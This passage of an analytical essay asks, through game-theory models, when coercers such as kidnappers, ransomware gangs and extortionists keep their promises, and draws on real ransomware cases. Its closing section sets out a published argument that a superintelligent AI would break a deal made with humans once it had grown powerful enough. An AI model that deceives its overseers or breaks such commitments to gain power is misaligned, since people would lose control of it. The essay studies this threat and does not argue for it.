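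He then brought the danger back with an assumption. At step 4, the kidnapper kills the hostage with probability

a × (1 − offer/demand)

where a is a number between 0 and 1. If a is 0.5, the probability is 0.5 when the family offers nothing, 0.25 when it offers half and zero when it pays in full. So p is now 0.5 and q is zero. The kidnapper still gains nothing by killing the hostage, but his conduct depends on what the family pays, which gives it a reason to pay.

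The family now has to weigh the ransom against the risk to the hostage. Suppose it counts the hostage's death as a loss of 120, a is 0.5, and the police have a 0.2 chance of catching the kidnapper. If he demands 50, paying in full has an expected loss of 40, because the family has a 0.2 chance of getting the money back. Offering nothing has an expected loss of 60. A smaller offer would save some money but raise the expected loss from the hostage's death by more than it saved, so the family pays the full 50.

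If the kidnapper demands 100, the family's best offer drops to 25, and the hostage dies with probability 0.375. If he demands more than 150, the family offers nothing. He does best by demanding the largest sum the family would pay in full, which is 50 with these numbers. He kidnaps only if his expected takings of 40 exceed his expected loss from punishment.

If both sides play this way, the kidnapper gets the ransom he asked for and releases the hostage. The family pays because of what he might have done if they had offered less.

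If better policing raises the chance of capture from 0.2 to 0.4, the family is more likely to get its money back, so it is willing to pay more, and the kidnapper's best demand rises from 50 to about 67. His expected takings stay at 40, but better policing still discourages kidnapping because he is more likely to go to prison.

Selten's kidnapper resembles the coercer that is spiteful towards defiers, though his killing is a lapse rather than a choice he benefits from. Iqbal and colleagues suggest that he might kill this way if he thinks the family can afford the ransom and is refusing to pay. That seems plausible for some kidnappers. But Selten assumes that full payment removes all danger, and a family dealing with a cruel kidnapper would have little reason to believe that.

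Iqbal and colleagues propose a variant in which the kidnapper may kill the hostage even after a full payment. They add a positive number β to the formula, so the probability of a killing becomes a × (1 − offer/demand + β). When a is 0.5 and β is 0.2, the probability is 0.6 if the family offers nothing and 0.1 if it pays in full. Without β, these probabilities would be 0.5 and 0, so a full payment reduces the risk by 0.5 in both versions.

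### The effect of a better chance of catching killers

Selten assumed that the police were equally likely to catch the kidnapper whether he released the hostage or killed her. Iqbal and colleagues give the two cases different probabilities. If killing the hostage raises the chance of capture because the police try harder to catch killers, releasing her remains the kidnapper's best choice. By killing her, he would lose the ransom and be more likely to go to prison.

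A higher chance of capture after a killing can also lower the ransom. Suppose the family's loss if the hostage is killed is 120 if the killer escapes but 90 if the police catch him, because the family would at least see him punished. The chance of capture after a release stays at 0.2. If the chance after a killing is also 0.2, the kidnapper's best demand is 47.5. If the chance after a killing rises to 0.8, the best demand falls to 40, because the family expects a killing to be slightly less bad and will pay less to avoid it. (Iqbal and colleagues say in one sentence that the demand rises, but in their formula it falls whenever the family would take some comfort from the killer's capture.) They conclude that the police should put extra resources into catching kidnappers who kill, which makes kidnapping less profitable and gives kidnappers more reason to release their hostages.

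Iqbal and colleagues note that a kidnapper may do better by killing the hostage if releasing her raises his chance of capture. This would apply to a hostage who could identify him. Whether her family can then protect her by paying depends on when they pay. In Iqbal and colleagues' model, as in Selten's, the kidnapper collects the ransom only if he releases her, so a larger offer gives him more reason to do so, but many real targets have to pay first.

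Suppose the police would catch the kidnapper with probability 0.6 if he released the hostage and 0.2 if he killed her. He values escaping after releasing her at 0, being caught after releasing her at −50, escaping after killing her at −20, and being caught after killing her at −80. If the family has paid nothing, the expected value is −30 for releasing her and −32 for killing her, so he lets her go.

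Now suppose the family has already paid him 50, which he keeps unless the police catch him. Releasing her is worth −10 to him, because he then has only a 0.4 chance of keeping the money. Killing her is worth 8, because it raises that chance to 0.8. The payment gives him more reason to kill her, since she is the person most likely to make him lose it. If the family could instead pay him only when he released her, releasing her would still be worth −10 but killing her would be worth −32, so he would release her.

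### Why punish someone who has given in?

The usual objection to worrying about betrayal is the one modellers give for leaving it out, that it would be a pointless expense.

This is true of an indifferent coercer in a single encounter, but it is equally true of punishing someone who refused, since hurting the target after it has refused won't produce the money. If the effort of harming someone for no gain is a good reason to trust the promise, it is also a good reason to ignore the threat. Someone who believes the threat must think the coercer has some reason to harm a target that refused, and must then ask whether compliance would remove that reason. It might for a spiteful coercer, but not for a sadist, because the harm is part of what he wanted.

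A defender of the objection could reply that coercers often use harm to change a target's mind. A torturer has a reason to continue while the prisoner is silent, and loses it when the prisoner talks. This difference between compliance and defiance is real, and it's probably why many people find the objection convincing. But it depends on the prisoner still being able to give in. If both know that tonight's session is the last, the torturer has no such reason to hurt a prisoner who has stayed silent to the end. And a prisoner who has talked is safe only if the torturer doesn't enjoy hurting him and doesn't suspect that there is more to learn.

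Pauly gives further reasons why a coercer might punish a target that complied. The coercer may already have decided to use force and be bargaining only for show, as Japan was in late 1941. Troops gathering at a border look much the same whether they are there to threaten or to invade, so talks can help preserve surprise. Talks can also shift the blame, since a government that has made demands can later claim it used force as a last resort. Against such a coercer, p and q are both close to 1. A target that complies promptly and publicly may undermine that excuse, but this helps only if the coercer cares what onlookers think.

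A coercer may also want to weaken a rival further. Pauly acknowledges that attacking a target after it has made concessions means losing lives and money and damaging the attacker's reputation for keeping its assurances. But the attacker may care more about weakening its adversary. An attacker with these priorities is the predatory coercer from the table, and the concessions may have made its target easier to attack.

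The remaining reason to betray someone once is to set an example. Kissinger pressed for air strikes for this reason after the *Mayaguez*'s crew of forty had gone free. According to Pauly, he argued that in such situations the United States had to make clear that "it is we who define the hazards", recommended carrying out the strikes "ferociously", and later said that "we should not give the impression that we will stop."

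Kissinger's argument makes sense only if other people hear about the strikes. It relied on a belief that the strikes would deter them, and didn't require malice towards the Cambodians. A coercer who thinks this way may punish a target even after it has released its hostages, to discourage others from taking any. But onlookers may also learn that releasing hostages doesn't stop the bombing, which would give the next hostage-taker less reason to let anyone go.

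## When would such an agent keep its word for the sake of later gains?

Onlookers can also restrain a coercer, because later targets who hear of a betrayal may refuse to comply. A compliant target is then safe if the coercer cares more about the income it would lose than about the betrayal.

Let g be what the coercer gains by betraying one target, which in a single encounter was m + k − x. Let v be the extra profit it makes in each later round because targets believe its promise to spare them. Money later is worth less to it than money now, so for each round of waiting it multiplies the profit by a discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1. If one betrayal ends all trust for good, keeping its word today protects

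δv + δ²v + δ³v + … = δv/(1 − δ)

The coercer therefore keeps its word if δv/(1 − δ) is at least g, or equivalently, if δ is at least g/(g + v).

With v = 10 and g = 30, the coercer needs a discount factor of at least 30/40, or 0.75, to keep its word. If it is malevolent and the target's suffering is worth another 30 to it, g rises to 60 and the required discount factor to 60/70, or about 0.86. A malevolent coercer must therefore give more weight to later gains, but it can still have reason to keep its word.

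The discount factor must also include the chance that there will be no next round. A gang that values next month's money at 95 per cent of this month's, and has a 10 per cent chance of arrest each month, has a δ of 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. That is easily high enough for the indifferent gang to keep its word, but very slightly too low for the malevolent one. Police pressure that shortens a gang's life can therefore make it more dangerous to the people who pay it.

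Malice can also make v smaller, because a sadist nobody believes may still be able to hurt the people who refuse it. The calculations so far put this payoff at zero. Suppose instead that the agent can reach one refuser in ten and values each harm at 30. It then gets 3 a round without a reputation, so being believed adds only 7, and the discount factor it needs to keep its word rises to 60/67, or about 0.90. If it could reach one refuser in three, it would get 10 a round whether or not it was believed, and no amount of patience would make it keep its word. Later gains protect a compliant target only if the agent wants something from compliance that it can't get by hurting people.

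### What removes the restraint

An indifferent coercer with v = 10 and δ = 0.9 values its later profits at 90 today, so it would keep its word rather than gain 30 by betrayal. Several ordinary changes would make betrayal the better choice for it.

One is a larger gain from betrayal. If betraying a particular victim is worth 100, perhaps because someone else will pay that much for the victim's secrets, the coercer gives up the 90 and takes the 100.

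Betrayal can also be profitable for a gang that can start again under a new name, because it loses only the profits it misses while it rebuilds trust. If that takes three rounds, the loss is 9 + 8.1 + 7.29, or about 24, which is less than the 30 it gains by betraying.

A coercer also risks less from a betrayal that others are less likely to discover. If they find out with probability d, the expected loss is d × 90, so a coercer that gains 30 by betraying gains more than it expects to lose whenever d is below a third. For the malevolent coercer, with g = 60, the threshold is two thirds. If nobody can ever find out, reputation gives the coercer no reason to keep its word.

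Finally, later gains give the agent no reason to keep its word if everyone knows which deal will be its last. Suppose a gang plans to retire after ten kidnappings, and the families know this. At the tenth, the gang has no later profit to protect, so it will kill the hostage if it gains anything by doing so. The tenth family expects this and refuses to pay. The gang then has no reputation to protect at the ninth kidnapping, because the tenth family will refuse whatever happens, so the ninth family refuses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier kidnapping, so no family ever pays.

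If another kidnapping is always possible, no kidnapping is known to be the last, so the argument can't reason backward from it. That is why the agent can have a reason for restraint under the formula, which has no final round, but not in a fixed series of ten.

### Doubt about the agent's type

Selten found the same unravelling in a story about shops. He thought it paradoxical because real firms with a finite future seem to care about their reputations. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, showed that it takes little to stop the unravelling.

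In Kreps and Wilson's model, one monopolist faces a series of possible competitors. Each competitor decides whether to enter the market, and if it does, the monopolist either puts up with it or starts a price war that hurts them both. An ordinary monopolist loses by fighting. If there is a known last competitor, such a monopolist never fights, so every competitor enters. Kreps and Wilson then supposed that competitors see a small chance that this monopolist enjoys fighting.

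Suppose that a competitor loses as much from a price war as it gains from peaceful entry. It then enters only if it puts the chance of a fight at a half or less. If the monopolist does fight, as a tough one certainly would, the estimated probability that it is tough at least doubles. A probability of one in a thousand would exceed 1 after ten doublings, so fewer than ten such fights can occur. As long as more than ten competitors remain, even an ordinary monopolist would surely fight to protect its reputation, so they all stay out. It begins to accept entry without a fight only when few competitors are left.

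*Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1982), a companion article, develops a related point in more realistic settings. Even if every competitor knows that the monopolist dislikes fighting, the monopolist may keep pretending otherwise if each competitor is unsure whether the others know.

This monopolist benefits from the suspicion that it might be nasty, but a malevolent coercer that wants targets to believe its promise of safety needs them to think it might be the sort that keeps its word.

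Salonen and Wiberg (1987), in *Reputation Pays*, work through a case of this kind. A board hires someone for each of five periods. One candidate is reliable and always gives the board 0.5. The other is worth 1 to the board if he behaves well and 0 if he doesn't. The board thinks there is a one in three chance that he is the good type, who prefers to behave well. In each period, the bad type gets 2 if he is hired and behaves, 3 if he is hired and misbehaves, and 1 if the board passes him over and he does as he likes.

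The board would choose the dull candidate if it had only one period to fill. With five periods, it hires the risky candidate, and even the bad type of risky candidate behaves well for the first three. In the fourth, the bad type behaves well with probability one half. If he does, the board raises its estimate of the probability that he is good to one half, and hires him for the fifth period with probability one half. The bad type always misbehaves in the fifth period if he is hired.

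The bad type is indifferent between behaving and misbehaving in the fourth period because each gives him an expected total of 4 over the two remaining periods. Behaving brings 2 now and then an even chance of 3 or 1, while misbehaving brings 3 now and 1 later.

Raising his reward for misbehaving from 3 to 5 makes him keener to misbehave today, but it also makes being in the job on the last day more valuable to him. The pattern stays the same, except that the board now has to hire him for the fifth period with probability three quarters rather than a half. In a game like this one, where he doesn't discount the future, a stronger taste for betrayal needn't make him betray the board sooner, because it can also give him more reason to stay trusted until the end.

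A coercer that everyone knows to be treacherous cannot gain this way, because its targets have no doubt for it to exploit. But targets could be certain that an agent is malevolent and still wonder whether it keeps promises. A sadist who always keeps his word is malevolent, and a deceptive agent has good reason to pretend to be that kind of sadist for a while.

### Trustworthy in small things

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, studies someone who has to decide whether to trust a person with uncertain motives. Reliability can be communicated only through actions, so an enemy has a reason to act like a friend at first. It tells the truth when little is at stake to gain its listener's trust, then exploits that trust when a great deal is at stake. According to Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), trust-building in models of this sort is typically followed by exploitation that destroys the trust.

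Axelrod (1979) considered when to use a means of surprise. Using it usually risks revealing it, so its owner has to decide whether to use it now or keep it for something that may matter more. A reputation for keeping promises is a similar resource for someone who plans to break one eventually.

The coercer whose later profits were worth 90 would take a betrayal worth 100. But if it expects to meet, five rounds from now, someone whose betrayal would be worth 200, that prospect alone is worth 0.9⁵ × 200, or about 118, today. It would then keep its word to the present target so that it is still trusted when the richer one arrives.

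This makes a clean record hard to interpret. If a kidnapper has released fifty hostages after small ransoms, that is decent evidence that he will release the next one after a small ransom. It is much weaker evidence that he will do so after a ransom a hundred times larger, since both an honourable kidnapper and a patient treacherous one would have released the fifty. Better evidence for a target would be that the coercer has turned down a gain as large as the one it would get from betraying this target.

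### Ransomware as a repeated game

Criminals who use ransomware encrypt a victim's files and sell the key. They deal with many strangers, most of them only once, and usually want payment first. Ransomware is therefore a good test of whether the prospect of later gains can make a dishonest agent keep its word.

*To pay or not* (Cartwright, Hernandez-Castro and Cartwright, 2019) adapts Selten's kidnapping game to ransomware and adds the option of taking the money without returning the files. In a single encounter, this option gains the criminal nothing. Returning files takes effort, because victims need help with the key, and he makes that effort only to avoid the heavier punishment for destroying them. With a 5 per cent chance of capture and an extra punishment worth 20, he will take the money and not return the files if the effort is worth more than about 1. The victim expects this and doesn't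 pay, so the attack isn't worth making. If the effort is smaller, he returns the files anyway and never uses the option.

Incompetence also hurts the criminal. In the earlier example of Selten's game, where the victim valued the possible loss at 120, the best demand was 50. If the criminal's key fails one time in five after payment, the formula of Cartwright and colleagues lowers the best demand to 40. They conclude that he does best by being tough on those who refuse and fair to those who pay. But they doubt how well he can advertise this, because a victim who writes on a forum that "my files were destroyed" may not mention whether she paid.

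In *A reputation for honesty*, Fudenberg, Gao and Pei (2022) model a similar reputation, where a player is known for doing what it announces rather than for always taking the same action.

*Ransomware and Reputation* (Cartwright and Cartwright, 2019) models a criminal who meets a new victim each round, names a ransom and, if she pays, decides whether to return her files. In the simplest version, victims trust him completely until he cheats once, after which no victim trusts him again. He returns the files if the condition given earlier holds, where g is the effort he would save by not returning them and v is the average profit from a later victim.

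In their example, victims value their files at anything from 0 to 1, evenly spread, and returning files costs the criminal 0.01. His best ransom is about 0.5, which half the victims will pay. Cartwright and Cartwright put the discount factor he needs at only 0.02, but that figure leaves out the victims who would refuse, and their general formula gives 0.04. With either number, almost any criminal who cares at all about future income will return the files, because cheating saves so little.

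The pleasure a malevolent criminal gives up by returning the files has the same effect in the calculation as a higher cost of returning them. The calculation also allows for the fact that he can still enjoy destroying the files of people who refuse, whether or not he has a reputation. The following figures extend the example to this criminal.

| What returning the files costs him, lost pleasure included | His best ransom | Share of victims who pay | Discount factor he needs |
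|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.505 | 49.5% | 0.04 |
| 0.2 | 0.60 | 40% | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 25% | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | 0.90 | 10% | 0.99 |
| 1 or more | none worth asking | none | none is enough |

A more malevolent criminal demands a higher ransom for returning files, so fewer victims can pay it. He also has to be more patient for keeping his word to be worthwhile. If he values destroying the files more than any victim values getting them back, no ransom would be acceptable to both. But a moderately malevolent criminal with a long future would still return the files to victims who paid.

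All this depends on victims using what he does now to predict what he will do next. Cartwright and Cartwright also consider victims who can't tell one gang from another. His own conduct then hardly affects what anyone expects, so he has no reason to return files. Also, if victims are sure that nobody ever gets files back, they never pay, and a criminal who will never be believed has no reason to return them. So trust may never develop, even where the repeated-game condition could hold.

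Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Ransomware Negotiation*, reach a matching result. If there is no working record of how attackers have behaved, the victim refuses to pay and the attacker destroys the data. If there is such a record, and the victim can afford the ransom and thinks the data is worth it, she pays and he releases the data. The researchers assume that the attacker's reputation is worth more to him than the effort of releasing the data, but a target would want to know whether that is true.

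Most real victims know something about a criminal's record, but not all of it. Cartwright and Cartwright model this by having victims judge him by the last n people who paid. If n is 1, a single betrayal ruins him, so he should always return the files, provided he is patient enough. If n is 100, one betrayal lowers his apparent reliability by one percentage point, and he can make up for it by asking slightly less of the next hundred payers. With a ransom of 0.5, a discount factor of 0.9 and every victim paying, he loses about 0.045 in total, so he should cheat if returning the files costs 0.1. With n = 10, the same betrayal would lose him about 0.29, so he should return them.

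They also simulated 1,000 victims. When returning files cost little and the criminal didn't discount future gains, he made the most money by always returning them. With a cost of 0.1 and a discount factor of 0.9, he usually did best by never returning any, collecting payments from new victims until word spread that he didn't return files. The exception was when victims looked only at the last two cases.

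Gangs therefore benefit from brands and publicity. Cartwright and Cartwright say that CryptoLocker and CryptoWall had a good reputation for returning files, while WannaCry had a bad one. Cartwright and colleagues quote an FBI agent who said in 2015 that "we often advise people to just pay the ransom", which is very good publicity for gangs. But a good brand also attracts imitators, who can use it to collect ransoms without returning any files.

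### Promises a victim can check

A victim finds out within hours or days whether a decryption key works, and a family knows whether the hostage has come home. If these people talk, later targets can learn from what happened to them, so an agent concerned about its reputation should be most likely to keep promises like these.

Kidnapping for ransom fits this fairly well. In *Kidnap* (2019), the political economist Anja Shortland describes how insurers at Lloyd's of London turned it into a risk they could cover. The great majority of abductions in that market end with a release, often for a much smaller ransom than one might expect. A family normally deals with kidnappers only once, but the insurers and their negotiators do so repeatedly. They can compare cases, which gives a kidnapper some of the audience to watch how he behaves that a single family couldn't provide.

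These hostages had employers or insurers willing to pay, and professionals handled the talks. The kidnappers mostly wanted money. A family can't assume the same odds when facing an amateur who panics or a group that wants a public killing.

Ransomware victims who pay fare worse than the simple model would suggest. Cartwright and Cartwright cite a survey by the research firm CyberEdge, published in 2018, in which about half of the victims who paid got their data back. The insurer Hiscox surveyed 5,750 small and medium-sized businesses for its *Cyber Readiness Report 2025*. Of those that had paid a ransom, 60 per cent said they had recovered all or part of their data, and 31 per cent said the attackers had asked for more money.

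Some of these failures are probably due to bad software rather than betrayal. Cartwright and colleagues note that even criminals who send a real key, and what looks like real help with it, can't always restore every file. The victim suffers the same loss whether the criminal cheated or was incompetent, so q should include both. But offering to praise an incompetent criminal on a forum won't make him more careful, or at least not as easily as it would make a dishonest one keep his word.

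An average of this kind can also hide large differences between gangs. Cartwright and Cartwright point out that a recovery rate of 50 per cent could mean that every gang returns files half the time, or that half of them always do and the other half never do. A victim deciding whether to pay would gain nothing from learning the gang's name in the first case, but in the second would learn whether the files will be returned.

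Victims who pay are also not a fair sample of all victims. Suppose two gangs attack 100 victims each, and the first would return files to 95 per cent of those who pay and the second to 20 per cent. Victims know the gangs' reputations, so 80 of the first gang's victims pay but only 20 of the second's. Of these 100 payers, 80 recover their files, 76 from the first gang and 4 from the second. If everyone had paid, the rate would have been 57.5 per cent. A victim of the second gang who relied on the 80 per cent figure would greatly overestimate their chance of recovering their files, which is only 20 per cent.

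Some published figures are percentages of all victims, not just of those who paid. Zhang and colleagues report, from a survey by the security company Sophos, that around 56 per cent of organisations with encrypted data recovered it by paying in 2024. The other 44 per cent include organisations that refused to pay or restored their files from backups, so the figure measures how common it was to pay successfully and gives little indication of how often payment failed.

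Most of these numbers come from companies that sell insurance or security, and they depend on what businesses choose to admit. Managers who paid may prefer not to discuss it, whether they got everything back or nothing, so it isn't obvious which way the results are biased. I trust the surveys to show that kept and broken promises are both common, but I wouldn't rely on the exact percentages.

### Promises a victim cannot check

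Many ransomware gangs now copy a victim's files before encrypting them and threaten to publish the copies. They then sell a promise to delete the copies, as well as the key to decrypt the files. The victim can test the key but can't verify that the gang has deleted every copy.

In February 2024 the UK's National Crime Agency and its partners seized the systems of LockBit, which the agency called the world's most harmful cybercrime group. The agency found that the systems held data belonging to victims who had paid. LockBit had a brand to protect and plenty of future business, so it had about as much reason to keep its word as any gang. But keeping a copy costs almost nothing and might be useful one day, and the victims could not find out until the police took the servers. In the terms used above, g was small but d was close to zero.

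A gang can secretly keep a copy of stolen data, but the victim notices if it publishes the data or comes back for more money. A gang that cares about its reputation may therefore hold back from doing either. But the victim needs that restraint to last for as long as the data could hurt someone, which for medical records may be decades. Cartwright and colleagues suggest that a typical strain of ransomware might survive for only about six months before the authorities begin to close in. Once the gang breaks up, whoever still has the files no longer has its reputation as a reason to hold back.

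Something like this happened after the attack on Change Healthcare, an American company that processes medical claims, in February 2024. Its parent, UnitedHealth, paid a $22 million ransom to the group ALPHV, also known as BlackCat. One of the outside hackers who carried out attacks with the group's software then complained on a criminal forum that ALPHV had kept his share, and said he still had the data. ALPHV shut down. In April a second group, RansomHub, claimed to hold the stolen data and demanded another payment.

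ALPHV had little reason to keep its word, because the payment was very large, the group was about to disappear, and its members could go back to work under other names. If the affiliate's account is true, ALPHV cheated its own partner first. Even an honest ALPHV might have been unable to keep the promise UnitedHealth paid for, because someone else had a copy of the data and had been paid nothing to delete it.

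PowerSchool, which supplies software to schools, paid a ransom after hackers stole student and staff records in December 2024. It received assurances and supposed evidence that the thieves had deleted the data. In May 2025, someone holding records from the same theft sent demands to several school districts in the United States and Canada. A recording of files being deleted from one computer is very weak evidence, since a thief who has kept a copy elsewhere can make the same recording.

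PowerSchool paid the first demand, but the second demands went to the districts. A company that pays for silence may therefore be paying on behalf of other people, who remain exposed if the criminals break their promise and may know nothing about the criminals' track record.

These three cases came to light because police seized servers or someone made a second demand. Gangs leave nothing to find if they deleted the data, or if they kept it and never used it, so such cases can't show how often the promise fails. They do show that a gang can break its promise despite payment, a known brand or apparent proof of deletion.

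Hardly any of this evidence concerns coercers who enjoy causing harm. Ransomware gangs and commercial kidnappers mostly want money, and they lose little by sparing a victim. Their record supports the claim that a dishonest agent may keep a promise others can check, as long as breaking it could discourage future victims from paying.

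## Can an untrustworthy agent make its promise binding?

If nobody trusts a coercer's record, it can try to make betrayal impossible, or attach a penalty to it, before its target decides. Such an arrangement is called a commitment device. Even a malevolent agent that would enjoy betraying its target has a reason to give up that pleasure, because a target that expects to be hurt either way has no reason to comply. An agent that nobody believes therefore gets the pleasure of causing harm but not the compliance it demanded.

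Suppose a target would lose 20 by complying and 100 by being harmed, and a sadist would gain the 20 the target gave up. Harming the target is worth 10 to him whether or not it complies. Everyone knows this, so the probability of harm is 1 whether the target refuses (p) or complies (q). The target therefore refuses, and the sadist gets 10. If he could make himself unable to harm a target that had complied, q would fall to zero, the target would comply, and he would get 20. He would therefore give up anything less than 10 to bind himself in this way. A sadist who valued the harm at 30 wouldn't want to bind himself, because he would get 30 from harming a target that refused and only 20 from one that complied.

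The first sadist wants to be bound only until the target complies. Once he has the 20, he would rather be free to betray the target, so the device has to be one he can't undo. It also has to leave him able to hurt a target that refuses, or he loses his threat.

### Collateral, escrow and instalments

One device is collateral, which the coercer hands over and loses if it breaks its word. Medieval rulers sometimes gave up their own sons as hostages to guarantee a treaty. The sadist above gains 10 by betrayal, so his collateral must be worth more than 10 to him, or more than 20 if the betrayal has only an even chance of being discovered. The collateral doesn't have to be worth anything to the target.

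A coercer who hands over collateral to back his promise must trust whoever holds it to give it back. If the target holds it, the coercer now has to trust the target, who could keep it. Many coercers also have nothing suitable to offer. An anonymous extortionist, for example, can't easily hand over his house without revealing who he is.

Another device is escrow, in which a third party holds the payment and passes it on once the coercer has done what it promised. The kidnapper in the earlier example, who feared his hostage's testimony, did better to kill her if he was paid in advance, but to free her if he was paid on release. Escrow makes payment on release possible even if the family and the kidnapper don't trust each other. It needs a holder whom both trust, who can tell whether the hostage is free, and who is willing to work with kidnappers. The payment must also be worth more to the coercer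 than the betrayal. Once the holder has paid out, the coercer no longer risks losing the payment by coming back.

The two sides can also trade in instalments. A gang with ten hostages could free them one at a time, for a tenth of the ransom each. Neither side then risks the whole ransom at once, and a gang that cheats early loses the later payments. But someone has to go first in the last exchange. If the family pays first, a gang that would enjoy killing the tenth hostage has no further payment to wait for. A family that expects this won't make the last payment, which removes the gang's reason to free the ninth hostage, and so on back to the first, as with the gang that had a known retirement date. Instalments therefore work best when cheating at the end gains almost nothing. They also require something that can be handed over in parts, such as a company's files, which a criminal can decrypt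 in batches, so they can't be used for a single hostage.

Sometimes the target has to bind itself before the coercer's promise is credible. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) describes a kidnapper who would like to free his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will identify him. Both would be better off if the prisoner could commit himself to silence, but his word alone isn't enough. Schelling suggested that the prisoner could confess to something that exposed him to blackmail or, if he had never done such a thing, do one in front of the kidnapper.

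Suppose the kidnapper rates freeing the prisoner at −30, because of the risk of arrest, and killing him at −20. If the prisoner confesses a secret that makes him much less likely to talk, freeing him might rate −10, and the kidnapper would let him go. The secret has to be bad enough that the prisoner would rather stay silent than see it revealed, and the kidnapper has to be able to reveal it even from prison. The kidnapper could also use the secret to make a second demand. The confession removes only one motive for killing, so a kidnapper who would enjoy killing enough to rate it at −5 would still kill the prisoner.

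### A ransom enforced by code

A computer program can sometimes replace the escrow agent. Bhudia, Cartwright and colleagues (2023), in *Game Theoretic Modelling of a Ransom and Extortion Attack on Ethereum Validators*, work out how an extortionist might use one. On Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network, computers called validators check and record transactions. Each validator's owner deposits 32 units of the currency as a stake. If a validator breaks certain rules, the network confiscates at least one thirty-second of the stake, a penalty called slashing. It could take the whole stake if enough validators broke the rules at about the same time.

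An owner has two secret keys. The withdrawal key is used to withdraw the stake and can stay offline. The signing key runs the validator, so it has to be online, where it is easier to steal. A thief with only the signing key can't take the stake, but he can break the rules in the owner's name, which causes the network to slash the stake.

In the scheme that Bhudia and colleagues call Pay and Exit, the extortion goes as follows:

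1. The attacker names a ransom and sets up a smart contract, a program on the network that moves money when certain conditions hold.
2. The victim deposits the ransom in the contract and signals that its validators are leaving the network.
3. The validators wait to leave, which takes at least 27 hours or so. The attacker can still force slashing during this time.
4. If they leave without slashing, the contract pays the attacker. If he has them slashed, it returns the deposit.

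If slashing would cost the victim 100 and raising the money would cost it 5, the victim should be willing to pay any ransom below 95. An attacker who has demanded 90 gets it unless he slashes. Bhudia and colleagues allow that he may gain something by slashing, since the network rewards whoever reports an offence, and this reward makes his threat credible.

The same term in the model could stand for an attacker's enjoyment of the harm. A malevolent attacker who valued the slashing at 30 would still hold back for a ransom of 90. One who valued it at 120 would slash anyway, and the contract couldn't stop him. But the victim would get its 90 back, so it would lose 105 rather than the 195 it would have lost by paying him directly.

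The scheme works because the network publicly records whether a validator has left, and leaving is irreversible. After a validator leaves, the stolen key is useless, so the victim no longer has to care what the attacker wants. But the contract has to pay out only after the validators have left. If it pays out when they sign to leave, the attacker can collect the ransom and then force slashing while the validators wait to leave.

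Bhudia and colleagues compare Pay and Exit with a simpler scheme, Pay or Slash, in which the validators keep running and the contract pays the attacker if nobody slashes them for a fixed period. When the period ends, the attacker still has the key and can make the same threat again. They calculate that a rational victim would pay no more in total than under Pay and Exit, however many demands the attacker made. But they suspect that some victims would pay nearly that much the first time, hoping to end the threat.

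No contract can guarantee that the attacker has destroyed his copy of the key or hasn't sold it, because he can't prove either. A program can enforce a promise only if it can check whether the coercer has kept it, and only while it still holds the money. That excludes most of what victims want from an extortionist, such as deleting stolen files, keeping a secret or never coming back. A contract can take in facts from outside the network through a reporting service called an oracle, but the two sides then have to trust whoever runs it, much as they would a human escrow agent.

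### Binding by character

An agent might also bind itself by becoming the kind of agent that keeps its word. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier contrasted a straightforward maximizer, who always does whatever benefits him most at the time, with a constrained maximizer, who keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people he expects to do the same, even when he could gain by cheating them. Gauthier argued that it is rational to become a constrained maximizer, because people will make agreements with you that they wouldn't make with a cheat.

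This works only if other people can see what you are like. Gauthier supposed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can judge their dispositions better than by guessing, but not perfectly.

Whether it is better to be honest can depend on how often cheats pass as honest. Suppose that two people get 2 each if they both cooperate and 1 each if neither does. Someone who cheats a cooperator gets 3 and leaves the victim with nothing. Half the population are constrained maximizers and half are cheats. Two constrained maximizers who meet recognise each other and cooperate 80 per cent of the time. If cheats pass as honest in 20 per cent of their meetings with constrained maximizers, constrained maximizers average 1.3 and cheats 1.2, so it is better to be honest. If cheats pass as honest 40 per cent of the time, constrained maximizers average 1.2 and cheats 1.4.

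There is another reason a coercer can't rely on Gauthier's argument. His constrained maximizers keep agreements that are roughly fair, and he didn't think terms extracted by threats met that standard.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz et al., 2014) is about programs that can read each other's source code, so each can see exactly how the other decides. In the prisoner's dilemma, two prisoners each choose whether to inform on the other. If neither informs, both serve two years, and if both inform, both serve three. If only one informs, the informer serves one year and the other serves four. Each prisoner serves less time by informing, whatever the other does, but both serve less if neither informs than if both do.

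One of their programs, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, which here means staying silent. If it finds one, it cooperates, and otherwise it informs. A program that always informs can't exploit FairBot, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate.

Two FairBots cooperate with each other, though this is less obvious because each seems to be waiting for the other. The result follows from Löb's theorem in logic, which says that if a formal system can prove "if this statement is provable, then it is true", it can prove the statement itself. Here, the statement is "both FairBots cooperate". If there were a proof of it, each FairBot would find the proof and cooperate, so the statement would be true. The system can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that both cooperate. Both programs find that proof and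 therefore cooperate.

Neither result helps a skilled liar whose target can't see how it makes decisions. In Gauthier's terms, such a liar is taken for honest as often as an honest person is. If cheats in the example could pass as honest 80 per cent of the time, they would average 1.8 and constrained maximizers only 1.0, so an agent that can fake honesty has no reason to become honest. FairBot would never cooperate with a program whose code it couldn't read, because it couldn't prove anything about what that program would do. If the liar showed its target some code, the target would still need to check that this code was making the decisions.

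A target that can't see the coercer's character can't rely on it, and the coercer gains nothing by improving it. The coercer might still keep its promise if something else restrains it, such as a payment held in escrow.

### Would a superintelligent AI keep a deal?

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argues that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human, would probably wipe us out. An essay in its online supplement, *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises*, applies some of the reasoning above to such an AI. In the essay's example, a young AI is indifferent to what people want, but they can still shut it down. They offer to let it grow into a superintelligence if it agrees to spend a significant share of the universe's resources on a future they would consider wonderful. The essay advises against this deal on the grounds that the AI would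 break it. The argument has three premises.

**The AI probably has no built-in honour.** People sometimes keep promises even when they would gain by breaking them. The usual explanation is that a good reputation benefits people who deal with each other repeatedly, and that a general dislike of cheating was easier to evolve than the ability to work out when our reputation was at stake. According to the essay, training an AI probably wouldn't produce the same dislike. Even if training did give the AI some preference about promises, the AI might satisfy it in a strange way that was of no use to us.

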